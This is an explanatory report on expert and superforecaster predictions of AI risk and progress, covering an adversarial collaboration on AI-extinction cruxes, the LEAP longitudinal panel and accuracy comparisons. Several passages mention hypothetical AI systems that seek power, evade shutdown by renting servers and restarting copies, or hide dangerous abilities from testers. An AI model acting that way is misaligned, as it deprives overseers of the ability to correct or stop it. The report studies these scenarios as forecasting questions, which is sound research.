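| AI, acting on its own, heavily influences a democratic election | 2% | 20% / 20.9% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
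| The computing power needed for a leading benchmark result falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 32% / 23.1% | 2% | 0.3% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, often from a different person, so the numbers in a row may not be consistent. The medians for the METR question are especially uncertain. An appendix to the same study gives the risk after a positive finding as 30.5 percent for the concerned camp and 0.25 percent for the sceptics.

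In each camp, the question with the highest VOI was whether people its members already trusted would change their minds. If alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned camp would also become much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates at all. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants took a change of mind among their peers as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared. That inference makes sense for the participants, but it doesn't help an outside observer who hasn't decided which group to trust.

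The camps had no top questions in common, apart from their interest in their own peers. The concerned participants wanted to know about progress on alignment, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technology and demonstrated harm. Six questions had no value for the median person in either camp. They included whether US economic growth would average 4 percent a year and whether AI would write published review articles and top-ten phone apps without human help.

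### How much of the gap would the top crux close?

Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, which gave 121 pairs, and looked for the question that would bring each pair closest together. The METR question, in either its ten-minute or its one-hour version, came first for 49 pairs. No other question came first for more than seven pairs.

For the one-hour version, the median pair consisted of a sceptic and a concerned participant with the aliases Blake and Yael.

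| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance of a positive finding | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% |

They are now 22.7 percentage points apart. The gap would grow to 30.3 points after a positive finding and shrink to 19.2 points without one. Their compromise probability for the finding is 22.2 percent. The expected gap is therefore

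0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

which is 1.0 point, or 4.6 percent, less than today. Rosenberg and colleagues give 5.35 percent and 1.2 points. The 5.35 percent is correct on the logarithmic scale used for VOD, but the 1.2 points apparently come from applying that percentage to the ordinary gap. On either calculation, about 95 percent of the disagreement would remain.

Even the expected one-point narrowing depends on the compromise probability. If Yael's 31.5 percent probability of a positive finding is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because Yael's current estimate already allows for both answers. If Blake's 15 percent is right, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The gap narrows only if METR finds nothing, which is the likelier outcome and would make Yael somewhat less worried. A positive finding would widen the gap, because Yael would become more worried and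 Blake would hardly react.

The share is so small partly because the sceptics start with such low estimates. A person's expected future estimate must equal their current one, so whatever questions are chosen, someone at 0.1 percent cannot consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of ever reaching 1 percent, or more than a 0.5 percent chance of reaching 20 percent. The concerned participants' estimates have further to fall, but a quiet period up to 2030 would still leave seventy years in which AI could cause a catastrophe.

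Two sides can be far apart even when one question could settle much of their disagreement, though Rosenberg and colleagues also suggest that such sides would already disagree less. For example, the imaginary Alice and Bob are 59 points apart, but one question should remove much of their disagreement because they agree on how dangerous AGI would be and disagree only about whether it will arrive. The real camps disagree about the danger too.

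The results also varied a lot around the median pair. The METR question would remove 23 percent of the disagreement between a sceptic called Flint and a concerned participant called Riley, mainly because Riley thought a positive finding more likely than not and would be reassured without one. Within the concerned camp, a positive finding would make five people much more worried and two much less worried. One of those two, Ume, would lower their estimate from 60 percent to 3 percent, reasoning that a dangerous AI clever enough to pass such a test would probably hide its abilities, so one that revealed them would probably be safe.

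All these figures are for one question at a time, since the study did not collect forecasts for combinations of answers.

### What do the camps disagree about?

Critics of the XPT had suggested that the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the arguments for AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion, and "moderate" seems more accurate. When they asked participants for the best arguments on both sides, each camp's summary of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents had written. But the researchers judged the match themselves and did not ask participants whether they felt understood. Some participants said, unprompted, that the other camp had misunderstood them.

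Different expectations for the years to 2030 explained little of the gap, as the METR question illustrates. The camps' longer-run expectations differed much more, though both expected AI to become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. But the concerned camp's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Sceptics argued that important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and societies might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

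The survey also included a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| At least one bad outcome from AI | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| from 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| from 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| none in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

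The last row implies a 40 percent chance of a bad outcome for the concerned camp and 30 percent for the sceptics. (The rows are separate medians, so they don't add up to 100.) Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the camps agree more when they consider longer periods and a wider range of harms. The wider range of harms seems to matter more. The camps' final estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of about 170. Including milder outcomes by the same deadline reduces that factor to 4.6, and extending the deadline by centuries then reduces it to 1.3. The sceptics' 30 percent includes those milder outcomes, so it is not a long-run estimate of extinction.

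The two camps disagree mainly about what AI would do by itself. The median probability that AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 was 12 percent among the concerned and about 0.02 percent among the sceptics. The medians for extinction caused by people misusing AI were much closer, at 0.5 and 0.03 percent. The disagreement also goes beyond whether a few people would survive in remote places, since the medians for AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years were 32 and 1 percent.

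A disagreement about the burden of proof underlies these numbers. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim is extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI will wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned camp pointed to how many large animals died out after humans arrived, and thought the extraordinary claim was that humans will go on living safely beside something more intelligent.

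Teshi, one of the concerned participants, described the difference between the camps as one of assuming success or failure by default. Suppose a sceptic thinks four separate things must go wrong for humanity to die out, and gives each a 20 percent chance. Multiplying them gives a risk of 0.16 percent. If a concerned forecaster instead thinks three things must all go right for humanity to survive, and gives each a 90 percent chance, the risk is 27 percent. These numbers are invented, but they seem reasonable in both cases, and the results are close to the camps' real estimates. Evidence about any one step would not settle which list of steps is right.

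### What this means for judging the forecasters

The camps had similar expectations for some AI capabilities by 2030, so those outcomes will give little reason to trust one camp over the other. For example, the median concerned participant gave a 65 percent chance that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs by then, and the median sceptic gave 70 percent. If it happens, the result will favour the sceptics only slightly.

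The two camps differed more about how governments would respond. The concerned camp gave an 80 percent chance that the US would require AI systems to be tested before release, and the sceptics gave 10 percent. The result will favour the concerned camp's forecast by 8 to 1 if the requirement arrives and the sceptics' by 4.5 to 1 if it does not. Yet this was one of the six questions with no value of information (VOI) for the median person in either camp. The finding that the best crux would close about 5 percent of the gap therefore applies only to event evidence. The same questions could provide a lot of track-record evidence, although someone who predicts regulation well may have no special insight into extinction.

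One answer to a question can also be much stronger evidence than the other. A positive METR finding would favour the concerned camp's median forecast by 25 to 1, but a negative one would favour the sceptics' by only 99 to 75. If the sceptics are right, it would take eight or nine independent questions like this one, all resolving negatively, to reach odds of ten to one in their favour.

### Objections to the study

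Each camp had only eleven people, chosen because the two sides disagreed, so the medians may not represent wider groups of experts or superforecasters. When Rosenberg and colleagues redrew samples from the same participants, the concerned camp's top few questions mostly kept their ranks. The sceptics' top question ranked above each of the others in about 75 percent of samples, but much of the order below it was noise. Redrawing can't correct for how the Forecasting Research Institute chose the participants, and Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that opinions within each camp varied too much for broad conclusions. The institute has released everyone's conditional forecasts under aliases, along with its code, in its *adversarial-collab* repository, so others can check the calculations.

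The wording of the cruxes is a more serious problem. In the METR question, evading shutdown might only require an AI to rent servers from several cloud companies and restart any copy that someone turned off, or it might require breaking into secure data centres, which is far harder. Blake thought a positive answer might mostly show that testers could push a model into suspicious behaviour. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that worried people may imagine an alarming version of an event while sceptics imagine a harmless one that barely meets the criteria. They say better wording would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

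Small changes to a question sometimes reversed which camp gave the higher probability. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned camp gave a 65 percent chance that at least four of twelve proposed US policies on AI would be in place by 2030, and the sceptics gave 15 percent. In one-hour forecasts on a version that required at least five policies, the concerned camp gave 36 percent and the sceptics 50 percent. The sceptics' probability more than tripled even though the condition was stricter, so which camp gets credit for predicting regulation could depend on which version an observer scores.

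Thinking for longer also changed how people interpreted events. In the ten-minute version of a question about two increasingly destructive AI disasters, the median concerned participant would have raised their estimate of the risk to 37 percent if the disasters happened. In the one-hour version, the figure was 17 percent, which was lower than if the disasters did not happen. Rosenberg and colleagues offer no fix for this, but they present the cruxes as a first attempt and invite readers to find better ones.

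### The mathematics crux

Events have already met the conditions of one of the ten-minute questions. It was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets computers check each step. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs, according to Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

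The question also required "key pieces" of the solution to come from prompting an AI system, with researchers at Open Philanthropy as the judges. That wording fits the account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), in which Alpöge guided the search himself but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

In 2023, the median sceptic had given this a 20 percent chance and the median concerned participant 10 percent. The result therefore favours the sceptics by two to one, although both camps thought it unlikely and had spent only ten minutes on the question. By the participants' own account, the event itself should barely change their estimates of the risk. If AI solved such a problem, the median concerned participant expected to put the risk at 20 percent and the median sceptic at 0.12 percent, the same as the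 two camps' medians when the project ended.

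## What can be learned by asking the same experts again over several years?

In 2023, the participants in the adversarial collaboration said that an AI solution to a famous mathematical problem would barely change their estimates of the risk. Researchers could check this prediction only by surveying them again. A longitudinal panel routinely surveys the same people and records changes of mind as they happen, so researchers can compare those changes with what people said would change their minds. It also produces many more resolved questions per person than a single tournament does.

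The main example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a survey roughly every month for at least three years, each with five or six forecasting questions. Panellists usually give forecasts for several dates at once and explain their reasoning in writing. The first three surveys produced 1.7 million words of explanations. Researchers can use these to look for forecasters who were right for the wrong reasons, which scores alone can't show.

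### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It listed highly cited computer scientists and economists, contributors to leading AI models, staff of well-funded AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, and let invitees recommend others. At least one of the first three waves was completed by 339 experts: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also took part.

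Murphy and colleagues' counts imply that about 7 percent of the roughly 4,000 listed experts completed a survey, and only 3.5 percent of those listed for their work in industry. By contrast, 60 of the 67 invited superforecasters joined. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14 percent of the experts invited but 28 percent of those who responded, while employees of the top AI labs made up 18 percent of those invited but 8 percent of those who responded.

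Murphy and colleagues corrected for both differences by giving some people's answers more weight, and their main results hardly changed. But weighting can't show what the missing people would have said. The correction roughly doubles the influence of the lab employees who responded. If their colleagues declined because they were busy with unreleased models, and that work leads them to expect faster progress, the panel will still miss their opinion.

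The panel's experts are also a much broader group than the concerned camp in the earlier studies. On most questions they agree with the superforecasters, who expect slightly less progress, and the four kinds of expert hardly differ from one another. Individual experts differ far more than these groups do. Disagreement between experts accounts for 51 percent of the variation in their forecasts, and the uncertainty each expert expresses accounts for the rest. LEAP is therefore better suited to identifying which individuals to trust than to settling whether to trust experts or superforecasters.

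### Dropout and effort

The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23 percent between the first and second waves, then by 4 percent between the second and third. By spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8, about two-thirds of the 399 who took part in the first three waves. Retention was better than in the XPT, which lost half its experts within months. The dropouts could still distort the results if, for example, people who find AI less important lose interest sooner.

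Low effort may be a bigger problem. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or about eight minutes per question. One question, about the share of US work hours assisted by AI, required nine numbers (three percentiles for each of three dates) and a written explanation. The timer paused when people left the page, so these times exclude any research done elsewhere. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes per survey, although the institute pays superforecasters $83 per survey and experts $167. Both groups can also win prizes for accuracy. If the superforecasters turn out to be more accurate, their extra effort could be part of the reason.

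Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and calls his own forecasts there "formal (if rushed)". In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he publicly checks them against events, which panellists rarely do.

Unlike human experts, AI forecasters don't get tired or drop out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) publishes weekly forecasts of catastrophic risk from a group of leading AI models, including forecasts that assume faster or slower AI progress. But if newer models replace older ones, a change in the forecast could come from the news or from the change of forecaster, an ambiguity that a panel of the same people avoids.

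### Do more questions make a better test?

Three years after the XPT, 38 of its questions had resolved, and the institute scored participants' forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. LEAP completed nine waves in its first year. At that pace, it will have asked about 150 questions after three years, although many have deadlines in 2030, 2040 or later. If people's scores on different questions were unrelated, scoring four times as many questions would halve the margin of error when comparing two forecasters.

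In practice the scores are related, because so many of the questions depend on how fast AI advances. If *n* scores have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they say as much about a forecaster's accuracy as this number of independent scores:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.1 between questions, 38 questions are worth about 8.1 independent ones, and 150 are worth about 9.4. At that correlation, no number of questions would be worth more than ten. The 0.1 is only an illustration. LEAP's correlation is probably higher than the XPT's, since the XPT also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

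For example, two of the five LEAP forecasts Todd checked fell outside his stated range, and in both cases AI had advanced much faster than he expected. He says his forecasts from that period were too slow because he gave too much weight to the chance that the rapid progress since 2024 would slow down, and because he misjudged how benchmark scores climb. Both errors would have affected his forecast for any benchmark, so a third miss of the same kind would have added little information about him.

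The correlation matters for the organisers' main plan. Murphy and colleagues intend to find the people who are most accurate on short-run questions and see how their long-run beliefs differ from everyone else's. Soon after the Wave 4 survey closed, an AI model reached a coding score that the median expert had expected in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* then repeated the aim. If the panel's questions give only as much information as nine or ten independent ones, many of the people at the top of a ranking of more than 300 will have been lucky. Most of them will also have expected fast progress, so their other beliefs may just be the ones that usually go with that expectation.

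One safeguard would be to choose the best forecasters on one set of questions and test them on another. LEAP should help because it covers AI's adoption and effects on society as well as its capabilities. A forecaster who expects large changes in every area might do well on questions about benchmarks and badly on questions about employment.

### The first repeated question

In Wave 1 (summer 2025), panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-point scale devised by the statistician and writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panellist divided 100 percent among the levels, from which an expected level can be calculated.

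The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel the same question again in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who completed both waves.

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
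| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters more than halved, from 0.36 to 0.17. The superforecasters finished almost exactly where the experts had started.

The level that forecasters rated most likely changed more noticeably. The share of experts whose top choice was "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 percent. Among superforecasters, the most common top choice went from "technology of the decade", with 38 percent, to "technology of the century", with 43 percent, by spring 2026. These figures make the change look larger than it was, because a small shift in probability can change which level comes first.

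Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74 percent gave an expected level within one point of their first answer, 15 percent rose by more than a point and 11 percent fell by more than a point. The rises and falls partly cancelled out, so the small average increase understates how much individual answers changed. Some of the people who moved had presumably reconsidered. Others may just have answered quickly and differently the second time, as the superforecasters in the conditional trees study did when they rated the same questions two months apart. Repeating the question after a week, when little had happened, would show how much of the movement is noise.

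### What movement towards the other camp shows

When asked again nine months later, the superforecasters raised their forecasts for 2040. People with consistent beliefs can't expect to raise their estimates later, so the increase suggests that the news over those nine months made AI look more important than the superforecasters had expected. The experts were surprised in the same direction, but by less. Nobody can yet say which group's forecast was more accurate.

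If the later estimates are better informed, the superforecasters' move towards the experts' higher estimates is weak evidence in favour of people who gave high numbers in 2025. But the institute publishes the panel's results, so the superforecasters may have copied the experts without learning anything new about AI. In that case, the convergence would not be evidence about who was right. The written rationales might show why the superforecasters changed their estimates, and an experiment that hid the results from a random half of the panel could show whether seeing them causes estimates to converge.

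The groups could also agree about AI's importance while disagreeing about its danger, since a technology of the millennium might be wonderful or terrible. The superforecasters had moved up the scale, but in the same wave 70 percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 58 percent of experts.

Repeated forecasts also allow a test that doesn't depend on the outcome. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, uncertainty can be measured as p × (1 − p). If a person's beliefs are consistent, the squared changes in their estimate should, on average, add up to the fall in their uncertainty. Suppose someone's estimate of extinction falls from 20 to 10 percent and then returns to 20. The squared changes add up to 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02, but uncertainty is 0.16 both before and after. One case like this could be chance, but if many panellists moved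 back and forth like this, they would be overreacting to the news. If they instead kept moving in the same direction in small steps from one survey to the next, they would probably be reacting too slowly.

Long before 2100, researchers could run this test on estimates of catastrophe if they asked the same questions several times. The test can expose poor reasoning, but it can't show that anyone is right, because a forecaster who never changes an estimate, whatever happens, passes perfectly.

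### A vote share reported as a probability

Another Wave 1 question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans. The institute's white paper, published on 10 November 2025, reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28 percent chance that it would most closely match the slow one.

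Instead of giving such probabilities, the panellists had predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. Two readers publicly pointed out the difference later that month. The expected share of votes for the rapid scenario depends on the chance that progress is rapid, the share of the panel that would call it rapid if it were, and the share that would call it rapid if it weren't, so panellists with very different beliefs can give the same answer.

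| Chance of rapid progress | Share voting "rapid" if it happens | Share voting "rapid" if it doesn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 23% |
| 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |

The expected share has to equal the probability only in the second row, where the panel always agrees on the correct answer. Election forecasters face the same difficulty. Barnfield and colleagues (2025) point out that converting a predicted vote share into a probability of winning requires knowing how much the vote share might vary.

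The institute accepted the criticism and, by early December, had corrected the white paper and the post announcing it to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. At least one superforecaster on the panel said that he had misread the question, and if the people who wrote it could confuse a share with a probability, many respondents probably did too. The data can't be corrected, because nobody knows how each person read the question.

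The institute's researchers defended the design by saying that a panel vote lets them score forecasts in 2030, when people may still disagree about which scenario came true, and that they trust the panel's collective judgement more than any one member's. They also noted that each of the white paper's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. That is fair, but this question was among the most important of the 18 in the first three waves for anyone interested in how fast AI will advance overall. One critic suggested asking for people's own probabilities first, then adding a question about the panel's vote that could be scored.

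Summaries of LEAP have drawn criticism more than once. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) complained that the institute's post about Wave 5 left out qualifications that were in the full report. Good Judgment supplied the panel's superforecasters, so it is not a neutral critic, but the scenario dispute shows why readers should check the original question before relying on a headline figure.

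### When the panel decides the answer

Even when carefully worded, a question settled by a panel's later opinion rewards people for predicting their colleagues' opinions, as reciprocal scoring did in the XPT. Those colleagues may disagree about what has already happened as well as about what will happen. One critic thought even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher, while some panellists told the institute that this scenario had already happened.

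Dropout can change the result too. Suppose 30 of 100 panellists would call progress rapid and 70 would not. If half of the 70 leave before the vote, the share voting "rapid" rises from 30 to 46 percent, even though the pace of AI progress is the same and nobody has changed their mind.

In Wave 8, the institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. Asking directly for the chance of a majority avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities. But few of today's panellists will be alive in 2100, so the answer may depend on people who have not yet joined the panel.

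The missing scenario probabilities also make it harder to check whether people update as they said they would. In Wave 9, in May and June 2026, the median expert put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). If we leave out the moderate scenario for simplicity, someone with these estimates whose probability of rapid progress rises from 20 to 50 percent should raise their overall estimate of the risk from 3.6 to 6 percent.

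Checking this requires the person's own probability of rapid progress at both dates, which can't be inferred from a predicted vote share. The simplest check is to wait until the end of 2030, see which scenario has come true and ask everyone for a new estimate. The panel's first three years end more than two years before then, so the institute would have to extend the panel or bring its members back.

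## Who has forecast AI progress more accurately so far?

So far, almost everyone has expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. In the XPT, AI specialists underestimated progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI can do, but superforecasters underestimated it more. The specialists were no more accurate than the superforecasters when the comparison also covered climate technology and other subjects. In a later survey, a group made up mostly of people worried about AI came close on most benchmarks for 2025 but made large errors about revenue and public opinion.

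### The first XPT results

The 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025 included questions on three tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Participants also forecast when AI would reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results.

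| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The experts did better, though they too thought all four of these results unlikely. If each result counts as separate evidence, the ratios multiply, and together they favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four results depended largely on how quickly language models would improve after 2022. If they count as one piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

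Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant.

One reason is that four questions have little effect on an average over 38. When the four AI questions are scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. If the groups had tied on the other 34 questions, their overall averages would have differed by only 0.025.

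The experts also did worse on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million, 32 and 60 times the actual amount. The experts were further off on the price of green hydrogen too. The AI and climate specialists were presumably mostly different people, but both groups expected more from their own technology than the superforecasters did. Those higher expectations proved more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The AI results alone therefore can't show whether the experts understood AI better or were just more optimistic about their own field.

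Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. The no-change rule would have failed on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule and had only a weak advantage over the no-change rule. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

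Other AI questions in the XPT resolve in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9 percent. If he does, the result would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

### LEAP's forecasts and the results so far

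The table compares some of LEAP's forecasts with what happened, using the Forecasting Research Institute's reports and Todd's October 2026 comparison. Annualised revenue is a company's current rate of revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd, higher than most panellists: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
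| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | Median expert: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success | Medians for end of 2026: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most panellists: about 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

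FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Most of the panel expected slower progress than Todd did, so the typical forecast was even further off than his. Only 23 percent of the experts expected AI to solve the benchmark by 2030, according to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, a secondhand summary of the panel's results. AI had nearly solved it more than four years before that deadline.

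The error on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, was also large, but it involved very few problems. According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's report, the hard section had 15 problems at the time. If so, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent by solving five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. Todd gives a score of 53 percent by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. Panellists clearly underestimated progress, but a different set of problems could have made the error look much larger or smaller.

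On software tasks, AI reached about the level the panel expected for the end of 2026 before the survey had even closed. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, and an AI's time horizon is the length of the longest task it can complete at a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours, and the panel expected it to roughly double by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had already doubled the record. Todd had forecast 6 hours for the end of 2026, and thought in October that this was on track.

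By then, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts on this measure. They expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts' median was 2030 and the public's was 2037. Superforecasters' and experts' medians are close on most LEAP questions, so the results so far are mainly evidence of an error they share.

Forecasts of mathematical discoveries were even further off. The panel's experts gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60 percent chance by 2040, AIgazine reports. They answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems a year later, and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. If the experts thought a breakthrough equally likely in every month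 up to the end of 2030, their forecast implied only about a 4.5 percent chance by November 2026.

Other groups did no better on this question. Todd points out that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI solving an open problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of it happening by the end of 2027. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics thought such a breakthrough more likely than the concerned participants did, so people who expected fast progress in general did not always expect it here.

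Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on economic output or employment by now.

### The worried forecasters surveyed by the AI Digest

The AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, asked its readers in late 2024 and early 2025 to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and the social network X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the respondents as fairly junior. About 73 percent reported some professional or academic experience of AI, and four-fifths of that group had five years or less.

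They were also much more worried than most people. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90 percent expected them by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. The respondents therefore resemble the concerned camp more than LEAP's experts do, although nobody chose them to represent it.

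| Measure | Starting value given | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
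| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Respondents' forecasts were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and slightly too high on SWE-Bench Verified. They were 13 percentage points too low on OSWorld and 20 too low on Cybench. Some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would draw attention to the danger of AI-assisted hacking.

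The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky. During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best reported score from 2 percent to about 24 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 percent above it afterwards, so combining the two groups of answers produced a number close to the result. The RE-Bench result is also uncertain because it comes from one model tested on five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have scored higher.

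Even so, the AI Digest's respondents did much better on FrontierMath than LEAP's panellists, who answered later and knew more. The respondents expected a score of 40 percent by the end of 2025, while even Todd's relatively high LEAP forecast was only 32 percent by the end of 2026.

Respondents underestimated revenue the most. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $6.4 billion in annualised revenue. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple each year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Only 58 percent of the ranges for revenue contained the actual figure, compared with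 87 percent for SWE-Bench Verified.

By contrast, they overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast for the share of Americans who would name it as the country's most important problem was more than three times the actual share. Some of the highest forecasts came from people who expected job losses and safety concerns to suddenly increase public attention.

The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its own models. Respondents gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65 percent for AI acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. They gave only 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, but OpenAI raised that rating too. Many respondents had doubted that language models would soon give much help to non-experts.

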